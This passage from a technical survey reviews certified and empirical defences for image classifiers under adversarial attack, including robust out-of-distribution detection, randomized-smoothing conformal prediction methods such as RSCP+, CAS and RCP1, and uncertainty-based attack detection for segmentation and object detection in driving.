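The table shows how well CIFAR-10 classifiers recognized CIFAR-100 images as unfamiliar. Attacks altered only the CIFAR-100 images, with a budget of 0.01, about a third of 8/255. The guaranteed AUROC is the lowest value the interval calculation allows.

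| Training | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | AUROC, no attack | AUROC, attacked | Guaranteed AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 90.1% | 0.843 | 0.130 | 0 |
| Outlier exposure | 90.7% | 0.924 | 0.110 | 0 |
| ACET | 89.3% | 0.907 | 0.745 | 0 |
| GOOD80 | 90.1% | 0.856 | 0.482 | 0.423 |
| GOOD100 | 90.1% | 0.700 | 0.547 | 0.542 |

Outlier exposure trains the network to be unsure about unfamiliar images, and ACET does the same with attacked ones. A guaranteed AUROC of zero means only that the calculation gives no useful lower bound, and attacks may be unable to lower the actual AUROC that far. ACET did best against the attacks that Bitterwolf and colleagues tried, but they warn that stronger ones might lower its score. GOOD100's AUROC under attack is almost the same as its guaranteed AUROC, so a stronger attack could lower it by no more than about 0.005, but at 0.54 it is barely better than chance.

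The guarantees were much stronger for datasets that are easier to tell apart. With a perturbation budget of 0.03, a GOOD100 network trained on house numbers had a guaranteed AUROC of 0.973 against CIFAR-100, and its accuracy was 96.3%. For handwritten digits against letters, with a budget of 0.3, the AUROC was 0.990 without an attack, but the guaranteed value was only 0.033. GOOD also does not protect images from the training distribution, so an attacker can still change the predicted label of a cat image or cause the image to be flagged as unfamiliar.

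*Diffusion Denoised Smoothing for Certified and Adversarial Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (Franco, Korth and colleagues, 2023) extends certified detection to image changes of limited Euclidean length. The method averages a classifier's output over many copies of an image with random noise added. With noise of standard deviation σ, a change of Euclidean length r can raise any label's average probability by at most about 0.80r/σ. For example, if σ = 0.5 and r = 0.25, a confidence of 0.30 can't rise above 0.70. The guarantee applies to the averaged classifier, and estimating the average reliably takes many runs per image.

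More noise gives a stronger guarantee but makes the image harder to recognize. *Adversarially Robust Industrial Anomaly Detection Through Diffusion Model* (2024) points out that this is a particular problem in factory inspection, because the noise can hide the small defects the detector is meant to find.

Franco and colleagues also built a complete detector, DISTRO. It removes noise from the image before classification and uses a separate network to estimate the probability g that the image is familiar. With K classes, DISTRO's confidence in any label is at most

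$$\frac{K-1}{K}\,g+\frac{1}{K}.$$

With ten classes, if g is guaranteed to stay below 0.2, the confidence stays below 0.28 whatever the classifier outputs. The reported improvements over earlier methods average about 13% on CIFAR-10 and 5% on CIFAR-100. These averages cover all the detection measures, so they do not show how much the guarantees alone improved.

### Later results against attacks

Mirzaei and Mathis report the largest improvement on a hard pair of datasets. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data and CIFAR-100 as the unfamiliar data, their detector, AROS, raised the AUROC under attack from 0.378 for earlier work to 0.801. With the datasets reversed, it rose from 0.290 to 0.670. They attacked both the familiar and the unfamiliar images, using AutoAttack and PGD with 1,000 steps.

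AROS treats the later part of the network as a system that changes over time according to a differential equation. Training pushes familiar and unfamiliar images toward different stable points, so that a slightly altered image settles at the same point as the original. Mirzaei and Mathis generate artificial features from regions where familiar features are rare, rather than collecting unfamiliar images.

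The stability theorem behind AROS shows that sufficiently small changes die out, but it does not establish that a perturbation budget of 8/255 is small enough. The evidence for that budget comes from attack experiments. Differential-equation networks can make gradients less useful to an attacker, so an independent test with attacks designed for AROS would make the result more convincing.

*RODEO* (2025), which trains a detector with unfamiliar examples adapted to the familiar data, reports smaller gains. Under PGD, the detector's AUROC was 0.695 with CIFAR-10 as the familiar dataset and 0.647 with CIFAR-100, compared with 0.691 and 0.548 for ATD. These figures are comparable with the 0.801 for AROS only if the unfamiliar datasets were similar, because CIFAR-100 is much harder to separate from CIFAR-10 than digits or textures are.

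*Sharpness-Aware Geometric Defense for Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (2025) reports an AUROC under attack of about 0.948 for its own method, SaGD, and 0.874 for ATD, with CIFAR-10 as the familiar dataset. The ATD score is far above the 0.693 that Azizmalayeri and colleagues measured when they attacked both groups, so the attacks or datasets probably differed, and some of SaGD's high score may come from an easier test. Increasing the attack budget to 16, presumably out of 255, doubled SaGD's error rate at a fixed detection level of 95%.

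## Prediction sets with guarantees under attack

Another defence enlarges every prediction set instead of trying to detect attacked images. Each set is made large enough to contain the true label, with the usual probability, after any change to the image within a stated budget. This requires a limit on how far such a change can move a nonconformity score, which the builder adds to the threshold.

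Suppose that no permitted change can raise any label's score by more than M, and that calibration on clean images with a 90% target gives the threshold q. The true label then scores at most q for at least 90% of clean images, and at most q + M after those images are attacked. Sets built with the threshold q + M therefore contain the true label for at least 90% of attacked images. This holds whatever the attack's objective, so it also covers attacks aimed at set size.

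### Finding the margin with random noise

For an ordinary network, M is usually too large to be useful, because a small change to the image can move a label's score from nearly zero to nearly one. Gendler and colleagues measured how badly ordinary sets fail under attack and proposed a remedy, randomly smoothed conformal prediction (RSCP). It uses the same smoothing as Franco and colleagues' certified detector, but averages the nonconformity score over copies of the image with added Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ. The noisy copies of two nearby images have similar distributions, so their average scores can't differ much.

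The worst case is a score that jumps from zero to one across a flat boundary, because no other score between zero and one lets an attack raise the average further from the same starting value. If a label's average score is 0.90, then 90% of the noisy copies lie on the high side, which puts the boundary 1.28σ from the image. An attack that moves the image by ε directly away from the boundary adds ε/σ standard deviations to that distance. With ε = 0.125 and σ = 0.25, the distance grows from 1.28σ to 1.78σ, and the share of copies on the high side rises to 96.3%.

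Yan, Romano and Weng (2024), in *Provably Robust Conformal Prediction with Improved Efficiency*, write the limit as

$$\Phi^{-1}\big(\bar s(x+\delta,y)\big)\le\Phi^{-1}\big(\bar s(x,y)\big)+\frac{\varepsilon}{\sigma},\qquad \|\delta\|_2\le\varepsilon,$$

where s̄ is the averaged score and Φ⁻¹ converts a share into the matching point on a standard bell curve, so that 0.90 becomes 1.28. On this scale the margin is the same for every image and label, M = ε/σ.

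With THR, an averaged score of 0.90 means an average probability of 0.10. The margin of 0.5 raises the threshold from 0.90 to about 0.963, so a label needs an average probability of only about 0.037 to enter the set. Because the probabilities sum to 1, this raises the maximum set size from ten labels to 26. The table shows the same calculation for larger Euclidean budgets with the same noise.

| Budget ε | Margin ε/σ | Minimum probability |
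|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.10 |
| 0.125 | 0.5 | 0.037 |
| 0.25 | 1.0 | 0.011 |
| 0.5 (RobustBench's Euclidean budget for CIFAR) | 2.0 | 0.0005 |
| 1.74 (8/255 on every value of a 32-by-32 image) | 7.0 | about 10⁻¹⁶ |

In the last row, every set contains practically every label. A guarantee at 0.125 therefore does not cover the FGSM and PGD attacks at 8/255 used in most of the earlier experiments, and no useful guarantee could cover them at this noise level. More noise would reduce the margin but also lower accuracy, as described earlier. In tests on CIFAR-10, Zargarbashi and colleagues found that weak noise gave the smallest sets at small budgets, but these sets grew quickly as the budget increased.

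### Does set size still signal an attack?

The system has to apply the margin to every image because it has no information about which ones an attacker has altered. Yan and colleagues point out that this enlarges the prediction sets for both clean and attacked images.

The three-class example shows how the difference can disappear. Suppose its softmax outputs are averages over noisy copies of the image. With ε/σ = 0.5, no attack can lower the true label's probability from 0.844 to less than 0.695, a drop slightly smaller than one unit of attack would cause. Two labels are above 0.10 both in the clean image and after one unit of attack. With the margin, all three labels enter both sets. The attack also can't change the top label here, because smoothing has made the classifier more resistant.

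Zargarbashi and colleagues directly compared prediction-set sizes for clean CIFAR-10 images and PGD images at a budget of 0.125 and noise of 0.25. They describe the sets for attacked images as slightly larger. This difference is in the direction an alarm needs, but they report only average sizes, with no detection rate or AUROC. With such a small difference in averages, the set sizes for clean and attacked images could overlap almost completely.

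Robust sets do support another kind of alarm, which flags every image whose set does not contain exactly one label. If an unflagged image is misclassified, its set lacks the true label, and the guarantee limits such cases to 10% of images under any attack within the budget. If an attack makes the classifier wrong on 50 images out of 100, the alarm flags at least 40 of them on average. This limit holds even when the attacker targets set size, but an alarm based on ordinary sets has no such guarantee.

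The drawback is false alarms. Yan and colleagues report an average set size of 2.29 labels on CIFAR-10, apparently for unattacked images, and this is one of their better results. With ten classes, an average that high requires at least 14% of the sets to contain more than one label, and the true share could be much higher. Tramèr's argument also applies here. An alarm with this guarantee and few false alarms would imply a classifier that is robust at half the budget, so the alarm can't be much easier to build than that classifier.

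### The error in RSCP and its repair

The RSCP guarantee assumes exact averages over all possible noise. But the system estimates each average from a few hundred noisy copies, and Yan and colleagues showed that RSCP doesn't account for the estimation error. Correcting for it is difficult because the threshold depends on every calibration image. With 10,000 calibration images and a 99.9% confidence bound on each error, the chance that all the bounds hold at once is about 0.0045%.

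Their repair, RSCP+, treats the estimate itself as the nonconformity score. Calibration and clean test images go through the same random procedure, so their estimates remain exchangeable. Only the test image then needs an error limit, once for its clean version and once for its attacked version. With N noisy copies, Hoeffding's inequality gives the limit

$$b=\sqrt{\frac{-\ln\beta}{2N}},$$

which fails with probability β. A label enters the set if its estimated score is at most

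$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(q+b)+\frac{\varepsilon}{\sigma}\right)+b.$$

The builder also calibrates for a coverage of 1 − α + 2β, to allow for the two chances of failure.

Yan and colleagues used 256 copies and β = 0.001, which gives b = 0.116. If q is 0.90, then q + b exceeds one, the highest possible score, and every label enters the prediction set. With 10,000 copies, b falls to 0.019, and a label needs an average probability of about 0.010 to be included. In their experiments with 256 copies, RSCP+ included all 10 classes on CIFAR-10, all 100 on CIFAR-100 and all 1,000 on ImageNet, so the sets were uninformative even though the guarantee was valid.

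They then changed the score so that the same corrections would admit fewer labels. *Post-training transformation* (PTT) replaces each score with its rank among the scores of 500 extra held-out images. It then applies a steep curve that maps rank 0.89 to 0.02, rank 0.90 to 0.50 and rank 0.91 to 0.98. The threshold lies near the middle of this new scale, where few images' scores fall. The corrections above would move the threshold only from rank 0.900 to about 0.906 if noise left the ranks unchanged, but noise does change them, so the real benefit is smaller.

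*Robust conformal training* (RCT) retrains the network. It uses part of each training batch as calibration images, adds the margin to a smooth version of the threshold, and penalizes large sets on the rest of the batch. The table gives the average set sizes with 256 noisy copies and a budget of 0.125.

| Method | CIFAR-10, THR | CIFAR-10, APS | CIFAR-100, THR | CIFAR-100, APS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
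| RSCP+ | 10 | 10 | 100 | 100 |
| RSCP+ with PTT | 2.29 | 2.69 | 26.06 | 21.96 |
| RSCP+ with PTT and RCT | 2.29 | 2.82 | 18.30 | 20.01 |

Most of the improvement came from PTT, which needs no retraining. RCT helped on CIFAR-100 but not on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, with a budget of 0.25, PTT's prediction sets under THR still contained all 1,000 labels until Yan and colleagues replaced Hoeffding's inequality with a tighter one, which reduced the average to 59 labels. On CIFAR-10, increasing the number of copies from 256 to 4,096 also reduced the average under THR, from 2.29 labels to 1.82.

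### CAS, BinCP and RCP1

RSCP uses only the average score, so it has to assume the worst distribution of scores with that average. CDF-aware sets (CAS), the method of Zargarbashi and colleagues, use the whole distribution of scores over the noisy copies. Suppose a label has a probability of 0.10 on every copy. RSCP would have to allow for an attack with ε/σ = 0.5 raising the average to 0.22. The full distribution rules this out, because no copy has a probability above 0.10 and the attack only changes how often each kind of copy occurs. Real distributions are less extreme, but CAS produced smaller sets than RSCP at every budget tested, and at larger budgets RSCP's sets were two or three times as large.

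CAS also handles the estimation error differently, by computing a pessimistic score for each calibration image and dividing the permitted chance of error among those images and the labels of the test image. This is practical with the 100 to 150 calibration images used in the experiments. It saves time because the system computes the bounds once, before any test image arrives.

A second guarantee covers attacks that alter the calibration images or their labels, which the alarms described so far don't cover. On CIFAR-10, changing one calibration label reduced the coverage of ordinary sets from 89.7% to 87.2%, and changing two reduced it to 85.9%. Choosing the threshold for the worst case restored coverage to 90% but increased the average set size from 1.41 labels to 1.58 for one changed label and 1.62 for two. Anyone building a system with calibration images from users would need this protection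 even if nobody attacked the test images.

CAS used 10,000 noisy copies per image. BinCP, a later method by two of the same researchers, needs about 200 to produce sets of the same size. It replaces the average score with a chosen percentile of the scores, such as the median. If ε/σ is 0.5, the median score of an attacked image can't exceed the 69th percentile of the clean image's scores, so a single calculation gives the limit for every image.

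Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2025), in *One Sample is Enough to Make Conformal Prediction Robust*, reduced the number to one. Their method, RCP1, adds noise once to each calibration image and once to the test image, then runs ordinary split conformal prediction with a higher target. The noise makes coverage itself change slowly under attack. If coverage on clean images is 1 − α′, coverage under attack is at least

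$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(1-\alpha')-\frac{\varepsilon}{\sigma}\right).$$

To get 90% coverage under attack with ε/σ = 0.5, the builder calibrates for 96.3% coverage. The calculation is the same as in the RSCP example, but applied to the coverage rate instead of a score. It doesn't require estimating an average, so it needs no allowance for estimation error.

RCP1's sets were about as large as those of BinCP with 64 to 128 copies. With a large pipeline that removes noise from each image before a vision transformer classifies it, processing 1,000 ImageNet images took 33 seconds with one copy of each and 71 minutes with 128.

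The guarantee is weaker in one respect because it holds only on average over the random noise. Zargarbashi and colleagues note that an attacker can break coverage if the noise is fixed, so the system has to draw new noise after it receives the image. They also found that the set for the same image varies much more between runs than under BinCP. An attacker might be able to resubmit an image until its set is small enough, as with a randomized alarm rule.

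They also warn against judging robust sets by average size alone. On ImageNet, a method that gives one label to half the images and all 1,000 labels to the rest has an average set size of about 500. A method that always gives 100 labels has a much lower average but is less useful. The same applies when set size is used as an alarm, since the first method shows which images need review and the second flags every image.

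### Margins from the network itself

Some methods compute the margin from the network's weights and need no noise. Jeary, Hosseini and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiably Robust Conformal Prediction*, present two versions of such a method, VRCP. Both use network verification, which bounds each output for every change within the budget, as the interval calculation in GOOD does. VRCP-I finds the best score that each label of a test image could have within the budget and compares it with the ordinary threshold. VRCP-C finds the worst true-label score for each calibration image and sets a higher threshold, so test images need only an ordinary run. Both versions work for the maximum norm and the Euclidean norm. Jeary and colleagues prove that the sets from both versions always contain the ordinary set for the same image.

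The tests used Euclidean budgets of 0.03 on CIFAR-10 and 0.02 on the other datasets. The table gives coverage (target 90%) and average set size on PGD images.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sets | 87.8%, 1.72 labels | 89.0%, 6.70 labels | 88.6%, 38.2 labels |
| RSCP+ with PTT | 98.3%, 8.36 labels | 92.5%, 26.4 labels | 93.1%, 90.6 labels |
| VRCP-I | 98.6%, 4.45 labels | 97.1%, 22.5 labels | 95.8%, 72.5 labels |
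| VRCP-C | 99.5%, 5.02 labels | 98.3%, 23.7 labels | 96.5%, 77.8 labels |

The attacks were so weak that ordinary sets lost only about one or two percentage points of coverage. VRCP-I restored the lost coverage, but its sets were two to three times as large and their coverage was well above the target. In the maximum-norm test, the attack could change each pixel value by at most 0.001, about a quarter of one grey level, so saving the image in the usual 8-bit format could remove the attack.

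The comparison with RSCP+ also depends on the classifier. PTT gave 8.36 labels in Jeary and colleagues' experiments but 2.29 in those of Yan and colleagues, although the latter used a budget four times as large and the ratio ε/σ was 0.5 in both. This is probably because Jeary and colleagues trained their networks without added noise, while Yan and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network had been trained with it, and networks need such training to classify noisy copies well. PTT's results also varied with the choice of held-out images, and it sometimes gave full sets.

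Verification took about 0.5 seconds per image for the CIFAR-10 network and 7.2 seconds for the larger CIFAR-100 network, compared with 0.09 seconds for smoothing. Jeary and colleagues say that exact verification of large networks would be too slow and that faster approximate methods would give limits too loose to be useful.

The Lipschitz-bounded networks that Thomas Massena and others combined with conformal prediction in 2025 are designed to limit how much a score can change. If a score can't change by more than L for each unit of Euclidean distance, the margin is Lε. With L = 1 and ε = 0.02, the margin raises a threshold of 0.90 to 0.92. This method needs one run per image and no verification, but it requires a network with a known limit.

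Zargarbashi and colleagues found that RCP1 gave smaller sets than VRCP and the Lipschitz method at small budgets on CIFAR-10. Some of the advantage probably comes from their model, a vision transformer with 97.9% accuracy before smoothing, because an accurate classifier gives small sets under any method. Still, smoothing has the practical benefit that it can be used with such a model without access to the network's weights.

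### A guarantee for most changes

*Probabilistically Robust Conformal Prediction* (Ghosh, Shi and colleagues, 2023) introduces aPRCP, a method that guarantees coverage when the change to the image is random, but not when it is the worst possible. For each calibration image, aPRCP scores many randomly changed copies and takes a high percentile of the scores. It then takes a high percentile of those values across images. For example, the 94.7th percentile within each image and the 95th across images give 90% coverage, because 0.947 × 0.95 ≈ 0.90. Each test image needs only one ordinary run through the model.

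Ghosh and colleagues tested random changes on networks with standard training, using Euclidean budgets of 0.125 for CIFAR and 0.25 for ImageNet. Ordinary sets fell short of the 90% coverage target. RSCP exceeded it by a wide margin, and with APS its sets averaged about 30 labels on CIFAR-100 and 60 on ImageNet. aPRCP's sets had about 20 fewer labels than RSCP's on both datasets.

In a separate test with attacks on networks trained with noise, coverage of ordinary prediction sets fell below 80% on all three datasets, while RSCP's coverage stayed above 95%. A variant of aPRCP stayed within two percentage points of the target coverage, and its sets contained at least ten fewer labels than RSCP's on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. That result is encouraging, but it applies only to the attacks tested, because a label can remain in the set under 99.9% of random changes and still be missing after the change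 an attacker chooses.

### Comparing the methods

The table summarizes the methods. The set sizes come from different networks and budgets, so they do not rank the methods.

| Method | Changes covered | Guarantee | Cost per test image | Example of average set size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RSCP | Euclidean | Worst case, if the averages are exact | Hundreds of runs | About 30 on CIFAR-100 (APS, budget 0.125) |
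| RSCP+ | Euclidean | Worst case | 256 runs | All 100 on CIFAR-100 (budget 0.125) |
| RSCP+ with PTT and RCT | Euclidean | Worst case | 256 runs | 18.3 on CIFAR-100 (THR, budget 0.125) |
| CAS | Euclidean, or flipped bits in binary data | Worst case, also for altered calibration data | 10,000 runs | Smaller than RSCP |
| BinCP | Several norms, depending on the noise | Worst case | About 200 runs | Similar to CAS |
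| RCP1 | Several norms, depending on the noise | Worst case, on average over the noise | One run | Similar to BinCP with 64 to 128 runs |
| aPRCP | Random changes of limited Euclidean length | Average over random changes | One run | About 20 fewer labels than RSCP on CIFAR-100 |
| VRCP | Euclidean, maximum and others | Worst case | One run, plus verification for VRCP-I | 22.5 on CIFAR-100 (budget 0.02) |
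| Lipschitz networks | Euclidean | Worst case | One run | Larger than RCP1 at small budgets |

For a large classifier and a Euclidean budget, RCP1 takes the least computation to give a worst-case guarantee, but BinCP is a better choice if the same image must get nearly the same set every time. VRCP is an option for small networks and very small budgets in the maximum norm. None of these experiments shows small sets at 8/255.

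### Training for useful uncertainty

Training can also make uncertainty more reliable under attack, without a guarantee. Liu and colleagues trained for smaller prediction sets, as did the researchers behind OPSA. Sournac, Ben Jmaa and Braeckeveldt (2026), in *Robustness Meets Uncertainty*, instead train a model to be more uncertain about its errors than about its correct answers. They judge it by *selective classification*, in which the model answers only if its uncertainty is below a cut-off. (In that field, "coverage" means the share of images the model answers, not the share of sets that contain the true label.)

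Evidential adversarial training (EV-AT) uses an evidential network, which outputs an amount of evidence for each class. During training, PGD searches for the image change that most alters the logarithms of the Dirichlet parameters α_k. The loss rewards correct evidence on the clean image and penalizes differences between the parameters for the clean and attacked images. If no logarithm changes by more than 0.1, no class probability can change by more than a factor of e^0.2, or about 1.22, which also limits the change in entropy. Training encourages small differences but can't guarantee them on new images.

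The main measure is the AUGRC, the area under the generalized risk-coverage curve. It equals the probability that, of two randomly chosen images, the first has a wrong label and yet lower uncertainty than the second. With an error rate e, and with A as the AUROC for separating wrong answers from right ones,

$$\mathrm{AUGRC}=\frac{e^2}{2}+e(1-e)(1-A).$$

A model can therefore improve its AUGRC by making fewer errors or by ranking them better. The table gives results for CIFAR-10 with basic image augmentation and a budget of 8/255. Each cell gives the clean result followed by the result under AutoAttack. The AUROC was calculated from the formula. TRADES-AWP and IKL-AT are earlier forms of adversarial training related to TRADES.

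| Training | Accuracy | AUGRC | AUROC for errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 85.1%, 51.6% | 2.79%, 12.32% | 0.867, 0.975 |
| TRADES-AWP | 84.9%, 55.9% | 3.58%, 11.26% | 0.810, 0.939 |
| IKL-AT | 85.0%, 56.2% | 3.48%, 11.27% | 0.814, 0.932 |
| EV-AT | 88.2%, 55.4% | 2.20%, 10.70% | 0.856, 0.970 |

EV-AT has the lowest AUGRC in both conditions. It ranks its errors better than TRADES-AWP and IKL-AT rank theirs, but slightly worse than standard adversarial training does. Its AUGRC is lower than that of standard adversarial training because it makes fewer errors. The results support the claim by Sournac and colleagues that methods with higher accuracy under attack can have less useful uncertainty. They give less support to the idea that EV-AT's uncertainty is better than that of standard adversarial training.

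This AUROC measures how well entropy separates wrong predictions from right ones, so it is weak evidence of how well entropy separates attacked images from clean ones. Both attacked and clean images are grouped only by whether the model classifies them correctly. The value of 0.97 under AutoAttack is therefore not a detection rate for attacks. It is probably also inflated, because the right answers come mostly from images that AutoAttack returned unaltered, which the model tends to classify confidently. PGD alters those images too, which should make right and wrong answers harder to separate.

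Even with this advantage, the earlier methods could answer few images safely. With AugMix, a different augmentation method, TRADES-AWP could answer 26% of the images under AutoAttack and IKL-AT could answer 23%, with errors limited to 5% of the answered images.

Sournac and colleagues tested EV-AT with PGD and AutoAttack, which try to change the label. They describe no test attack that also tries to keep the entropy low. Training against an attack on the evidence made little difference by itself. When they replaced that attack with an ordinary cross-entropy attack and kept the rest of the method, the AUGRC averaged over clean and attacked images fell slightly, from 6.67% to 6.38%, while average accuracy fell from 71.51% to 71.26%.

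## Segmentation, object detection and driving

A driving system needs more than one label per image because it has to determine where the road ends, where each pedestrian is and how far away the next car is. Its uncertainty estimates therefore form a map or a list with values for each detected box, instead of a single number for the image, and an attack can change some of these values without changing the rest.

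### From a map to one number

*Semantic segmentation* assigns a class such as "road" or "person" to every pixel. The network outputs a softmax distribution for each pixel, so each pixel has its own entropy and could have its own prediction set. An alarm for the whole image has to combine these per-pixel values into one number.

The simplest way to score a whole image is to average the entropy of its pixels, but an attack on a small area can barely change that average. For example, a pedestrian might cover an area of 40 by 100 pixels in an image of 512 by 1,024. If an attack raises the entropy of the pedestrian's pixels from 0.1 to 0.6, on a scale where 1 is the maximum, the average over the image rises by only 0.004. Ordinary differences between street scenes could easily be larger.

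A builder can instead average over small windows and use the highest window average as the image's score. In a 64-by-64 window that the pedestrian crosses from top to bottom, the same attack raises the average by 0.31. But predictions are also uncertain along object edges, so busy clean scenes will score high too. The builder should set the cut-off using the highest window average from each clean calibration image, because a cut-off chosen for a single window would produce far too many false alarms across 128 windows.

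### Detecting attacks on segmentation

Maag and Fischer (2023), in *Uncertainty-Based Detection of Adversarial Attacks in Semantic Segmentation*, average three measures over the image: the entropy, one minus the top probability, and how close the two highest probabilities are. They also use the average probability of each class. For Cityscapes, a dataset of German street scenes with 19 classes, this gives 22 numbers per image.

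They compared four detectors. The simplest applies a cut-off to the average entropy. Two others learn the normal range of the 22 numbers from clean images alone. The fourth, a logistic regression, also trains on images from one attack and is then tested on images from other attacks.

The attacks included FGSM and an iterative version of it, limited to changes of 4, 8 or 16 levels out of 255. Two others added a fixed pattern of up to 25.5 levels, computed in advance, to every image. One of these made the network output the segmentation map of an unrelated street scene, and the other deleted pedestrians from the output by giving their pixels the label of the nearest pixel from another class. Another attack changed only a rectangular patch of the image.

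Maag and Fischer report average detection accuracies of up to 100% on Cityscapes and PASCAL VOC, a dataset of everyday objects. Maag, Resner and Fischer (2024), in *Detecting Adversarial Attacks in Semantic Segmentation via Uncertainty Estimation*, extended the tests to more attacks, including PGD, and to five networks on Cityscapes, and found an average accuracy of 89.36%. They call this the "optimal" accuracy, presumably because they used the best cut-off for each test, which a deployed system would not know in advance. If half the test images were attacked, the false-alarm rate at this accuracy could be as high as 21%.

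Some of the success may not come from uncertainty. Several of the targeted attacks aim for the same street scene every time, so the average class probabilities would be nearly the same for every successful attack. A detector that uses these averages could learn to recognize that scene.

Both studies assume that the attacker knows the segmentation network but not the detector. Ledda and colleagues attacked the uncertainty map itself. They added dropout to a segmentation network trained on PASCAL VOC and ran PGD for 100 steps with a budget of 2/255. On clean images, uncertainty was high along the edges of objects and where the network had missed an object, so it marked many of the errors.

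Their minimum variance attack lowered the variance overall but had less effect at the edges, where the label changes abruptly from one pixel to the next. To remove these edges, they designed an attack that pushes every pixel towards the most common class in the image, usually "background". This attack lowered both variance and entropy at every pixel. A similar attack that pushed pixels towards a wrong label changed a large part of the segmentation map but did not lower uncertainty as much.

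The background attack is especially worrying for driving because it removes both objects and the model's uncertainty about them. An alarm that fires on high average entropy would miss it. An alarm for unusually low entropy might catch it, since a street scene normally has some uncertain edges, but an attacker could then erase only one pedestrian. Ledda and colleagues show results on two example images and give no detection rates, so it is unclear how often the attack works.

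### Boxes and missed objects

An *object detector* outputs a list of boxes, each with a class and a confidence. The class can have an ordinary prediction set. Conformal prediction handles the position by adding a margin to the box so that the box contains the whole object at a chosen rate.

The builder first matches predicted boxes to true boxes on held-out images. For each pair, the nonconformity score is the furthest distance by which the true box extends beyond the predicted one on any side:

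$$s=\max\big(\hat x_{\min}-x_{\min},\ \hat y_{\min}-y_{\min},\ x_{\max}-\hat x_{\max},\ y_{\max}-\hat y_{\max}\big).$$

The hats mark predicted coordinates. The threshold q is the same ranked score as before, and the new box is

$$[\hat x_{\min}-q,\ \hat x_{\max}+q]\times[\hat y_{\min}-q,\ \hat y_{\max}+q].$$

If q is 12 pixels, a box of 60 by 140 pixels grows to 84 by 164, which increases its area by 64%. A distant pedestrian's box of 10 by 24 pixels grows to 34 by 48, almost seven times its original area. The builder can avoid this by making the margin proportional to the box's width and height. *Confident Object Detection via Conformal Prediction and Conformal Risk Control* (2023), which studies railway signals, describes the trade-off between fixed margins, which enlarge small, distant boxes more in relative terms, and proportional margins, which add more to large, near ones.

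Each side of the box can also have its own correction. *TriCCOT* (2026), a system for detecting objects in space, calibrates each of the four sides with an error rate of α/4 to keep the total error rate within α. A correction can be negative if the detector regularly places a side too far out. *Conformal Object Detection by Sequential Risk Control* (2025) found a single margin for all sides more efficient in its experiment. *Adaptive Bounding Box Uncertainties via Two-Step Conformal Prediction* (2024) calibrates each class separately, so that good coverage for cars can't hide poor coverage for pedestrians.

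A fixed margin can't signal an attack, because every box gets the same 12 pixels whether or not the image was attacked. For the margin to be informative, the detector has to estimate its own error for each box. If that estimate is r, the builder can calibrate on s/r and use a margin of qr, which is wider for boxes with a larger estimated error. An attacker can then try to lower r, just as they can try to lower entropy.

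Missed objects are a more serious problem. According to the railway study, its guarantee applies only to true positives, the objects that the detector found. Suppose an attack makes a detector miss 40 of 100 pedestrians, while the boxes for the other 60 keep their 90% coverage. Measured coverage would still be 90%, but only 54 of the 100 pedestrians would be inside a box. The 40 missed pedestrians would have no box, prediction set or entropy to compare with a cut-off.

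### Printed patches

A physical attacker can cause this failure without altering the pedestrians. *On Physical Adversarial Patches for Object Detection* (2019) describes a patch that suppresses almost every detection by YOLOv3, a widely used detector, including detections of objects far from the patch. An alarm based on the uncertainty of the remaining boxes would have almost no boxes to measure. It would need a signal from the whole image, such as an uncertainty map, or from earlier frames in which the objects were still detected.

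*APRICOT* (2019), which introduced a dataset of photographed patches, adapted dropout uncertainty to another detector, Faster R-CNN. It also trained a network on images with digitally added patches to find patches directly. This network performed well on physical patches, although the paper warns that an attacker with access to it could probably evade it. The result shows that a trained network can recognize printed patches, but not that a classifier or detector becomes less certain when a patch is in view.

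Maag and Fischer's patch attack comes closer to testing uncertainty. They optimised the patch over many angles and viewpoints so that it would keep working as a camera moves. But they added it digitally to existing Cityscapes images, which leaves out the effects of printing, lighting and distance. Their experiments therefore do not show that an uncertainty alarm works on printed patches.

### Abstaining with two thresholds

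If an alarm fires, the vehicle needs a rule for what to do next. In *Beyond Confidence*, Kumar, Darabi and colleagues (2025) propose a perception system that gives no answer when it is too uncertain. It uses two thresholds on the score −log p, where p is a label's probability. The conformal threshold determines which labels enter the prediction set, and the abstention threshold determines whether the system answers.

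For example, a conformal threshold of 1.61 admits labels with a probability of at least 0.2, and an abstention threshold of 0.51 makes the system abstain when the probability is below 0.6. Kumar and colleagues do not say which label's probability they use for abstention, but it is presumably the top one, since the true label is unknown in use. If the top two probabilities are 0.70 and 0.25, the set contains both labels and the system answers. If they are 0.55 and 0.30, the set still contains both labels, but the system abstains. If an attacked image gets a probability of 0.98 on a wrong label, the set contains only that label and the system answers.

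The tests used CIFAR-100, ImageNet and ModelNet40, a set of three-dimensional shapes that stands in for LiDAR (laser distance) data. The disturbances were rain, fog, snow and motion blur at five strengths, with no adversarial attacks. Uncertainty rose as conditions worsened, and the average set size grew from 1.90 to 6.80 labels on CIFAR-100 and from 8.81 to 21.09 on ImageNet. Under heavy disturbances, the AUROC for identifying when to abstain was between 0.837 and 0.929 on CIFAR-100 and at least 0.980 on ImageNet.

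Those figures are encouraging for bad weather, but the system can also raise many false alarms and lose coverage. On ImageNet, it abstained on about half the images even under mild disturbances. A vehicle that slowed for half of its camera frames would be useless, although the rate may differ on the road because ImageNet contains photographs of objects, not driving scenes. According to the paper's summary, coverage is above 90%, but on CIFAR-100 it fell to 77.2% under heavy motion blur, where the guarantee no longer applies.

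### Error bounds that depend on where the vehicle is

Another approach is to determine before deployment how large a perception error the vehicle can tolerate. Waite, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *State-Dependent Conformal Perception Bounds for Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Autonomous Systems*, treat the network's estimate of the vehicle's position as the true position plus an error. If the error has a known limit, a verification program can calculate every position the vehicle might reach and check that none is dangerous.

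A single limit for the whole journey would be too cautious, because perception is harder in some places than others. Waite and colleagues therefore divide the possible positions into M regions and calibrate a limit for each. They record N complete runs, and for each run they keep only the largest error in region i, because errors from neighbouring frames are not independent. The limit for the region is

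$$\eta_i=\text{the score of rank }\lceil (N+1)(1-\alpha/M)\rceil\text{ among these }N\text{ errors}.$$

Dividing α by M ensures that all the limits hold simultaneously for a whole run with probability at least 1 − α. With 1,500 runs, seven regions and α = 0.05, the rank is 1,491, so only nine runs had an error above the limit in any given region.

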